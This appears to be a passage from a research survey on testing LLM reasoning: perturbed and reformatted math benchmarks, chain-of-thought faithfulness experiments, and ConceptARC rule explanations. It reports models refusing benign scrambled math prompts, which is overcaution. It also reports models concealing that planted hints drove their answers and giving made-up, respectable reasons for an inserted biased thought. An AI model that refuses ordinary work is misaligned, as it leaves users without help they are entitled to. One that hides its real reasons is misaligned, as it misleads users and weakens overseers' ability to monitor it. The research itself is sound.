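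The test is therefore better at ruling out memorized answers than at establishing how a model reasons. A model that remembered only that Sophie bought 14 balls would fail on Omar's 250 toys. But if a model had learned to subtract the listed items from the total whenever a problem has this shape, it would succeed with any names and numbers without working out why subtraction is right. Every version of a template requires the same method, so only an edit that changes the required method could reveal that a model was applying it blindly.

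## Problems edited to need a new method, or written in a strange format

Besides changing names and numbers, researchers have edited problems so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer, while keeping most of the wording. They have also changed how the text looks, for example by writing every second line backwards, without changing the problem or its answer.

### Small edits that defeat the old method

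*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edited competition problems from MATH. The original problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Vals AI stopped testing new models for its *MATH 500* leaderboard (2026), which uses a subset of the originals, because scores had levelled off. Gemini 3 Pro was first at 96.4%.

Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems and wrote two new versions of each. The simple version, usually made by changing numbers, can still be solved with the original method, while the hard version is meant to make that method fail. Both versions had to change as little text as possible and have a different answer from the original. A second annotator checked every answer.

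In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting together? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the question is how likely it is that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited problem right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its mistakes, it noticed that the three must be neighbours but answered 1/12.

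The table gives results for five of the 18 models, all of them now old.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The difference between simple and hard edits is too large to be due to chance. For o1-mini it is 16.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.

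The simple edits also exposed a more familiar kind of memorization, the recall of specific training problems. MATH has a training split, which developers can train on, and a test split. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from the training split but only 7% of their simple edits, about the same as the 5% it solved of the original problems from the test split.

### Harder problems or misapplied methods

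Huang and colleagues read a sample of 20 wrong answers to hard edits of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They traced about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. Because the sample is so small, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. If it is 40%, such errors account for about 22 of the 279 problems, or half of the model's drop in accuracy.

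Not all of those errors involved a misapplied method. One original problem is to find all integers n such that ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2 (⌊x⌋ means x rounded down), and the only solution is 5. The hard edit changes the denominators to 9 and 3 and requires only the smallest such n, which is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem would have required.

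Models rarely just repeated the original problem's answer. Every edit changed the correct answer, so Huang and colleagues could count these repeats, which made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard edits and 14 of GPT-4o's 169.

The design's main weakness is that the hard edits also make the problems more difficult. To make the old method fail, the annotators raised the degree of polynomials, removed helpful symmetries or made numbers too large for trial and error. A solver who had never seen MATH would probably do worse on such problems too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the extra difficulty, but they didn't test people or any other solver who could show how much of the drop it explains.

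In another experiment, they gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example before the hard edit. Of the 15 models tested both ways, 14 did better with this example than with a random problem from the same subject, which suggests that knowing the old method doesn't mainly hurt. The example did seem to mislead models on some problems. With it, o1-mini solved 24 hard edits that it had missed with no example, but missed 24 others that it had solved. Some of those changes must be luck, since the model's answers to the same problem vary from one attempt to the next.

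Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, asked more directly whether models keep using the old method. They had a language model label each step of a written solution with one or more of eleven strategies, such as splitting into cases, working backward or trying examples. They then measured how much the mix of strategies changed between versions of a problem, on a scale from 0 (identical mix) to 1 (no overlap).

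Six open-weight models attempted the 115 problems from the test split. Qwen3-8B scored 96% on the originals, 94% on the simple edits and 84% on the hard ones. Its mix of strategies changed by an average of 0.043 on the simple edits and 0.066 on the hard ones. The other five models also lost accuracy and changed their strategies more on the hard edits. So a lower score doesn't mean that a model reasoned as it did on the original problems. But a model that finds a problem difficult may do more checking and exploring whether or not it has noticed that the old method fails. A change of strategy can also be a change to another wrong one, and the strategy labels describe only what the model wrote.

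### Base nine and riddles without a trick

Changing the rules of a familiar task goes back at least to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual conditions in each. For example, models had to add in base nine, run a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base nine the digits stop at 8, so 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. Adding columns and carrying still works, but remembered base-ten sums don't help.

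A model might fail because it overlooked the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question that depends on the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the new rules, and in some tests of addition its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. This suggests that familiarity is one cause. Sixteen worked examples reduced the gap between the usual and new rules but did not eliminate it.

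These results are now dated. Wu and colleagues noted that the problems might not be equally difficult under the usual and new rules, since base eleven has an extra digit and sums in base nine tend to be longer. They also found that models and problems with higher scores under the usual rules tended to have higher scores under the new ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can both contribute to the same score.

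*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and avoided the problem of difficulty by changing a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

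| | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the edited riddles than on the originals, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini's drop was the smallest. Extra difficulty is an unlikely reason, because people found the edited riddles much easier. In 90.8% of the errors on edited riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

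Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model remembered a riddle better, its odds of solving that riddle were higher (an odds ratio of 1.43), but its odds of solving the edited version were lower (0.76). General ability would be unlikely to have opposite effects on the two versions, so this is good evidence that memory contributed to both the successes and the failures.

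The comparison between people and models is uneven because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle. The human scores therefore show that the edited riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but not whether people who do know them would avoid the same mistake. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" also suggests a trick. Some edited riddles turned out to have valid inventive answers, which the researchers accepted as correct.

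A more serious limit is that none of the models used its reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models might have caught many of these mistakes if they had worked through the problem before answering, as Bertolazzi and colleagues' models did with syllogisms. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared famous probability puzzles with versions that disguised the same mathematics in new wording. Accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the famous puzzles and fell by over 20% on average on the disguised ones, and the models without an active chain of thought did worst. One puzzle was a variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. Several models recommended switching, which is right in the famous version but wrong in the variant.

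### The same problem in a strange format

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems without changing the mathematics. It applies 13 transformations that a program can reverse exactly to the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The prompt explained the transformation and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it, except for the mildest transformation, which adds "not not" before numbers and adjectives and came without instructions.

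Some transformations replace words with others and supply a glossary. Some reverse the order of sentences, words or letters, and some interleave the problem with a second one that the model should ignore. The remaining four arrange the letters in a grid. In the "horizontal snake", the text runs left to right on the first line and right to left on the next, so "prime number" appears as "rebmun emirp" when it falls on a right-to-left line. In the "vertical snake", the text runs down the first column and up the second. In a grid with three rows, "prime number" becomes "p nr", "reue" and "immb", from top to bottom.

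| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open weights) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open weights) | 53% |

On the 2024 examination, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. The mathematics is the same, so the difference must come from recovering the text or from the extra work this takes. Language models read text in tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words. A vertical snake scatters the single letters of each word across lines, so the model has to reassemble the words.

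Golikov and colleagues concluded that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. The scores alone can't establish this, because a model that misreads one exponent may solve the resulting problem perfectly and still get no credit. Asking the models to recover the text without solving the problem would have shown how often they misread it. Wu and colleagues used a similar comprehension check for base nine.

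The experiment also limited each answer to about 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. It was probably repeating itself without making progress, but some models may have decoded a problem and then reached the limit before solving it. Golikov and colleagues say that a person with pen and paper would find the decoding trivial, but they didn't test anyone.

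They also tested models without the decoding step, by giving them several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models did worse on a problem when they had solved others first. In some of these models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy on the scrambled problems, which require a lot of decoding before the model can solve them. But it is only a correlation, because nobody blocked that attention to see whether accuracy recovered.

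The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that these models can usually handle an unfamiliar layout. The drops are weak evidence about how the models solve the problems, because a model that has recovered the original text can use anything it remembers about that problem, including the answer. Edits that change the answer, like those in *MATH-Perturb*, prevent a model from getting the problem right by recalling the original answer.

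### A score that fell because the model refused

Claude Opus 4.6 dropped almost as much as the weakest open-weight model, but for a different reason. Golikov and colleagues found that it had refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. They suspect, but didn't test, that its safety training or filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, which people sometimes do by hiding a forbidden request in code.

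If a model refuses a share r of the prompts and solves a share a of those it attempts, its score is

(1 − r) × a.

Suppose a model normally solves 95% of the problems and refuses none. If it refuses 55% of the scrambled versions and solves 95% of the rest, its score falls by 52 points, to about 43% (0.45 × 95%), even though it still solves the same share of the problems it attempts.

The refusals don't show that Claude could have solved the problems, either. In this example, it might have solved all of the refused problems or none of them, so its accuracy without refusals could be anywhere from 43% to 98%. Scoring only the attempted problems could overstate its accuracy, because a model may refuse the strangest formats and attempt the easy ones. The fairest comparison would be between the model's accuracy on the attempted prompts and its accuracy on the same problems in their original form.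 A refusal is still a failure for someone who needs the problem solved.

### New wording and faulty items

Ordinary rewording avoids most of the trouble with decoding, but makes it harder to be sure that the problem has stayed the same. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote textbook problems about algorithms to make them harder for other models. The average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems for which fast algorithms exist, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on problems from a class with no known fast algorithm. Much of the original success on the first group may therefore have depended on recognising the textbook wording. But the rewriting was adversarial and the comparison used only the last version of each problem, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of typical rewording.

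Sometimes the original items are faulty. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) audited three social reasoning benchmarks. Each question in the largest, SocialIQa, describes an everyday situation and offers three possible answers to a question such as how someone would feel. Two researchers reviewed each of its 1,954 development questions and found 576 faulty. Some were duplicates or had broken grammar, and others had several equally good answers or none that made sense.

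Without the faulty questions, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 80% to 92% and GPT-4's from 81% to 90%, which reversed their order. These figures imply that o1-preview had matched the answer key on about half of the faulty questions and GPT-4 on about 60%. Matching the key on a question with no clear answer is weak evidence of reasoning, yet those matches had put GPT-4 ahead. The gains may be inflated, because the researchers also used models' errors to find possible faults. If they were stricter with questions that models had missed, removing those questions would raise the scores automatically.

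Another benchmark, ToMi, also had faulty scoring. Its questions are about what characters in a story know and believe, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected word. About 30% of the model's answers marked wrong were correct but less specific, such as the room an object was in instead of the box.

Mousavi and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword each of the 1,378 sound SocialIQa questions in five ways, and the models' scores varied considerably between versions. They took this as a sign that the models relied on surface cues. They may well be right, but they checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, and a careless paraphrase of a social situation can easily change which answer is best. The models also had to answer with a single number and no explanation. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) found that models scored up to 24% higher on SocialIQa just from seeing the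 three options together instead of judging each one separately.

### Requirements for a sound edit

To learn about reasoning from edited problems, an experimenter has to know whether and how the edit changes the correct answer. The edited problem should also be as hard as the original for someone who has seen neither, and the best way to check this is to give both to people. The experimenter also has to have the edited items checked, because an error in the answer key looks like a failure of the model. Refusals, unfinished answers and misunderstood instructions should be counted separately.

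| Study | Effect on the answer | Difficulty | Checking | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Known; always changes | Hard edits are harder | Second annotator for every item | No separate count |
| Wu and colleagues | Known; follows from the new rule | Roughly matched by design | Many items generated by rule | Separate comprehension check |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Mostly known; some items have several valid answers | Edited items easier for people | Human coder checked 240 of the models' responses | Missing and ambiguous responses excluded |
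| Golikov and colleagues | Known; never changes | Same mathematics plus decoding, untested on people | Programs reverse each transformation | Refusals shown in a chart but included in the average drop |
| Mousavi and colleagues (rewordings) | Should not change | Not measured | 15% by hand | No separate count |

None of the studies meets every requirement. Fascendini and colleagues controlled for difficulty best, but they used only 30 pairs of riddles and tested models without their reasoning modes. Huang and colleagues checked their problems most carefully, but testing people who don't know the original problems would make their results much easier to interpret.

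It also helps to score the reasoning separately from the answer. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) did this for eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on multi-turn science tasks. Across 13 kinds of perturbation, average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2%, while the average score for valid reasoning fell from 95.2% to 91.4%. Scoring the reasoning this way assumes that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

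## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A reader can investigate a doubtful answer by reading the chain of thought, or trace, that the model wrote before it. The model found the answer by following a sound derivation only if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, the steps support the answer, and writing them caused the model to give it.

Any one of these conditions can hold without the other two. In the problem about Sophie's toys, the number of bouncy balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The table shows three invented traces that end in the right answer.

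| What the model writes before answering 14 | Valid steps | Steps support the answer | Text caused the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "31 − 8 = 23, so there are 23 more blocks than animals." It remembers the answer. | Yes | No | No |
| "31 + 8 + 9 = 50, and 64 − 50 = 14." It remembers the answer and picks numbers to fit. | No | Yes | No |
| A row of dots, which gives it room to calculate. | No | No | Yes |

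A reader can judge validity and support from the text, but not whether the written steps caused the answer. The model may have used the trace to reach the answer, or it may have reached the answer directly from the problem and produced the trace as a by-product. As *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out, a transcript can't show whether the model needed its trace. To find out, an experimenter has to change something and see what happens to the answer.

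### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit what determined its answer. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. Those models are long out of date, but later experiments use the same idea.

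Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions given to reasoning models, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hinted answer was always wrong. Models switched to it 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

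DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 75% of the time, almost double the rate Anthropic reported. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. A second judging method, which combined keywords with a panel of three other models, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68% to 99%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

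Some of the switches may also have been accidents. In one condition, Young gave no verbal hint and only reordered the options so that the chosen wrong answer came first. The models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 attempts, or about 3%. After the hint about an earlier conversation, they switched 650 times and acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate for any verbal hint. If 186 of those 650 switches were accidents, and the models acknowledged the hint in none of them, the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

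Hints that point to the right answer are more worrying on a benchmark, because an answer that depended on an unmentioned one would look like successful reasoning. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that any explanation in words must leave out most of a model's computation, so an unmentioned hint may make the explanation incomplete without making it false. The objection is reasonable if the hint only made the model slightly more confident, but less convincing if the model would have given a different answer without the hint, because the trace then leaves out the main reason for the answer.

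### Deleted steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace affected the answer. They cut the trace off after the step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability that the model gave to the answer it had originally reached. They did this with the step intact and with small random changes to its numbers. They then repeated both measurements after changing the numbers in all the earlier steps. The step's score is

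½(|P₁ − P₂| + |P₃ − P₄|),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and changed, and P₃ and P₄ are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are changed as well. If changing the step lowers the probability from 90% to 60% in the original trace and from 40% to 30% in the altered one, the score is 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less, meaning it shifted the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On problems from MATH, nearly 30% of the steps written by Nemotron3-Super-120B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and gave it the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

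A step can score low and still be useful. Early in a hard problem, the model may assign the answer a probability near zero whether or not the step is intact. A step that sets up the right equation could then score nearly zero even if all the later work depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher, which is consistent with this explanation, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

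The deletion test has a similar problem. Once a solution has been found, much of the work that led to it is no longer needed, and the remaining steps may even contain the answer. Stronger evidence comes from training a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with the low-scoring half removed. It still solved 88% of new MATH problems, while its average output fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third (the paper says 66%). So the model could find answers without much of the text it normally wrote.

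A redundant step may also be a valid check. Adding a column of figures a second time usually gives the same total, but it is still useful because it would catch a mistake in the first addition. To test whether models used their checks, Zhao and colleagues put errors in the earlier steps and left a correct check in place. The model sometimes ignored this valid check and gave a wrong answer. Steering the model's internal activity during the check corrected up to about 51% of these failures.

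Models may also keep writing long after settling on an answer, as they did in work by Boppana and colleagues cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

### Steps from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group trained small models from scratch so it could control what their traces contained. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each maze with A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, and recorded each cell when the algorithm added it to its list of cells to explore or finished with it. A program can check this record line by line, which is much harder with a trace in English.

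Some models learned from solutions alone and others from solutions preceded by the correct A* traces. A third group learned from swapped traces, each from a different maze.

| Training data | New mazes solved | Valid traces among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The models were also trained and tested on a second type of maze, with loops and open areas. The model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% of these mazes, while the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions then raised the correct-trace model's accuracy to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

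These results show that a model can benefit from writing a trace unrelated to the problem, but not that the answers of models trained on correct traces were independent of what they wrote. Depending on the trace could even explain why those models did worse, because one slip in thousands of tokens can cause a wrong answer, whereas a model trained on irrelevant traces gains nothing from relying on them. To test whether the answers depended on the traces, the researchers would have to alter a trace while the model was writing it.

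Kambhampati's group suggests in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that traces may help because they follow a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever that pattern means. This fits the finding that swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back up.

The maze models had only about 380 million parameters and were not trained on ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is still a small model. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all accepted that negative results from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

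### Dots in place of steps

A trace can also help without containing any words. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models to solve problems after printing a row of dots. The dots helped only with suitable training, and a 2023 test of commercial models had found no benefit from them.

Some larger models now benefit from meaningless filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler, such as dots or a count up from one, between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations.

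To check whether the model was using the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied its stored activity at the dot positions from one question to another. The two questions had the same number to add but asked about different facts. The model then answered the second question with the first question's answer 13% of the time. The dots had therefore carried information that affected the answer, although a reader could not have learned anything from them.

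Ordinary words might also give a model room to compute while describing something else. But Brauer and colleagues found evidence that written steps can match the computation. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, each intermediate value became detectable in its activity just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead, the values were spread across the positions in a pattern closer to the one seen when the model answered immediately.

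### Inserted errors

If a model's answer depends on its trace, an error in the trace should affect the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer for each of 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other subjects. They placed this reasoning at the start of a model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested 12 open-weight models and kept only the cases in which the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's original conclusion.

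A model had to meet two conditions to count as faithful. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the inserted text, unless it explained what was wrong before changing course. The insertion also had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. The models failed at least one condition in 49.7% of cases. They were faithful in 24% of cases on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions.

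Many of the failures do not necessarily show bad reasoning. In a silent correction, the model abandons the flawed reasoning without comment and gives a different answer. This makes the trace a poor record, but the correction may be good reasoning. Under the second condition, a model that followed the flaw to a wrong answer would pass, but one that openly identified the flaw and returned to its original answer would fail, because neither its conclusion nor its answer would have changed.

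Contradictions between reasoning and answer were comparatively rare without the inserted text, so the 49.7% does not estimate how often models ignore their own reasoning on ordinary questions. The score is also a poor guide to accuracy. Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31) after controlling for model and task.

Training seems to matter more. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. This makes sense if the reward depends mainly on the final answer, because recovering from an error then raises the reward, while writing the error down does not.

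### Right answers with wrong explanations

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the question instead of the trace. Its method, MATCHA, inserts stray tokens into a question, chosen to disrupt the model's explanation while leaving its answer correct. In one problem, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. With the stray tokens added, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 correctly gave the total as 16. Its explanation, however, counted 2 extra balloons for someone called "Amps-bal", reached 18, and included a remark that this didn't match its answer.

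Across three datasets, MATCHA caused five small models to give a right answer with a wrong explanation on 3.7% to 13.7% of the questions each had originally answered correctly. Llama-3-8B had the highest rate. The added tokens often changed its answers, and about one in five of the answers that stayed correct had a wrong explanation. Much of this effect came from adding any tokens at all, since random tokens caused the mismatch on 10.0% of this model's GSM8K questions, compared with 14.7% for carefully chosen ones.

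The models had to answer before they explained, so the explanation couldn't have caused the answer. Jiang and colleagues chose this order to keep the answer fixed while they disrupted the reasoning. The results therefore concern justifications written after the answer and provide little evidence about reasoning models, which write their steps first.

The order also greatly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved only 16% of GSM8K problems when it gave the answer before the steps. In 2024 tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Llama3-8B-instruct solved 74% of a sample of the same problems when it wrote the steps first. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but a gap this large suggests that most of the correct answers depended on the steps in some way.

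### Whether hard problems force a model to use its text

Models may ignore their traces on easy problems because they can solve them without writing anything, but they may have to use what they write on harder ones. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took traces that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

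Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, where its normal accuracy was 86.5%. The rate was 22.3% on MMLU (normal accuracy 74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (normal accuracy 57.9%). The errors on GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those on the other two were false claims in words, so Jia and Mu also compared errors of the same type. Numerical errors misled the model in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K.

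This supports the idea that models depend more on their written steps when a problem is hard for them. But a model may also be worse at noticing errors in hard problems, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A model that answered correctly on GSM8K may also have needed its written steps. It could still read the original question and write further steps, so it may have recalculated the altered number and relied on the new result.

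Even when a model needs its written steps to solve a hard problem, those steps may be unsound or a poor account of the solution. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of easy problems from the logic benchmark LogiQA and 38% of hard ones, where models tended to skip steps or contradict themselves.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested planted hints but made some of them hard to use. In its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), models received clues to the answers of mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose from, so a lucky guess was unlikely. One clue was a note in a computer file that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

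METR first measured whether a model could work out each clue without writing any steps. For clues that it couldn't, METR examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the model plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. The written steps often didn't state that the model was using a clue, even a complex one, but they almost always included the calculation the clue required.

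METR's results are the best evidence that hard problems force models to write out useful reasoning, but they have limits. METR's prompt pushed models to use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, and this may have made the models more open about using them. The results with dots also show that a model can sometimes do more computation with meaningless text than when it answers immediately, so a problem too hard for an immediate answer may not require readable steps, although METR's models nearly always wrote them.

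### What a reader can learn from a trace

A reader can check a trace as an argument without knowing what caused the answer. If a necessary step is invalid, the trace doesn't establish the answer, even if the answer is right. The model may have used better reasoning that it didn't write down, but the reader has no evidence of it. If the steps are valid and lead to the answer, the answer is correct, but the model may have remembered it and written the derivation to fit. That possibility matters little to someone who only needs a proof, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model could solve a problem it hadn't seen.

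A trace can also reveal a shortcut without stating it. METR showed o3 the problems and traces, but not the clues, and asked whether each model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 3.8% of the genuine solutions. That is accurate enough to be useful when clues are common, but if only 1% of the answers on a benchmark depended on a clue, about four in five flagged traces would be genuine solutions.

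What a model writes outside its trace is less informative. In a rough keyword count by Young, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, compared with 28.6% of final responses. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by inserting thoughts into models' traces. One thought was to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because he was human and the model hated humans. Across 50 such lists, Qwen3-235B normally included the expected name 99.8% of the time, but only 8.1% after the insertion. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the model's answers gave the inserted reason in only 17.9% of cases and usually gave a made-up, more respectable one instead.

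*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses a trace to explain an answer also test whether the trace is faithful and report the result. Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces.

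## ConceptARC: correct grids from unintended rules

Experimenters can also ask a model to state the rule behind its answer and compare it with the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Several groups have done this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule from these demonstrations and apply it to a new grid, the test input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

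Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only ideas that people have from early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. But a correct grid doesn't show that the solver used those ideas. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that a program that solves one puzzle about counting may have used a strategy that works only on that puzzle. They therefore wrote easier puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "count" and "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test inputs, which makes 480 inputs in all.

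The tasks within a group look quite different. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver compares the two halves of a grid and copies both if they match, but only the left half if they don't. In a few tasks, copying the test input is a shortcut to the right answer. Moskvichev and colleagues expected that no shortcut would work for most of a group, so consistent success across a group would be good evidence that the solver had the concept.

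### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC task, each grid contains several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. Beger and colleagues compared the rules that a person and three models gave for it. The person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude Sonnet 4 gave much the same rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, smallest first, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two.

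Models usually receive the puzzles as rows of digits, with each colour coded as a number from 0 to 9. The numbers are arbitrary, but they allow a model to treat one colour as smaller than another. Gemini's rule fitted every demonstration but failed on the test input, and Gemini's grid was wrong. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

In another task, the grid is a single row and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by numerical code and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted the demonstrations and produced the right answer. Both rules give 5 for a row with colours 2, 5, 8. If the order is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

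Beger and colleagues call a rule intended if it captures the designer's concept, unintended if it fits the demonstrations without capturing that concept, and incorrect if it doesn't fit them.

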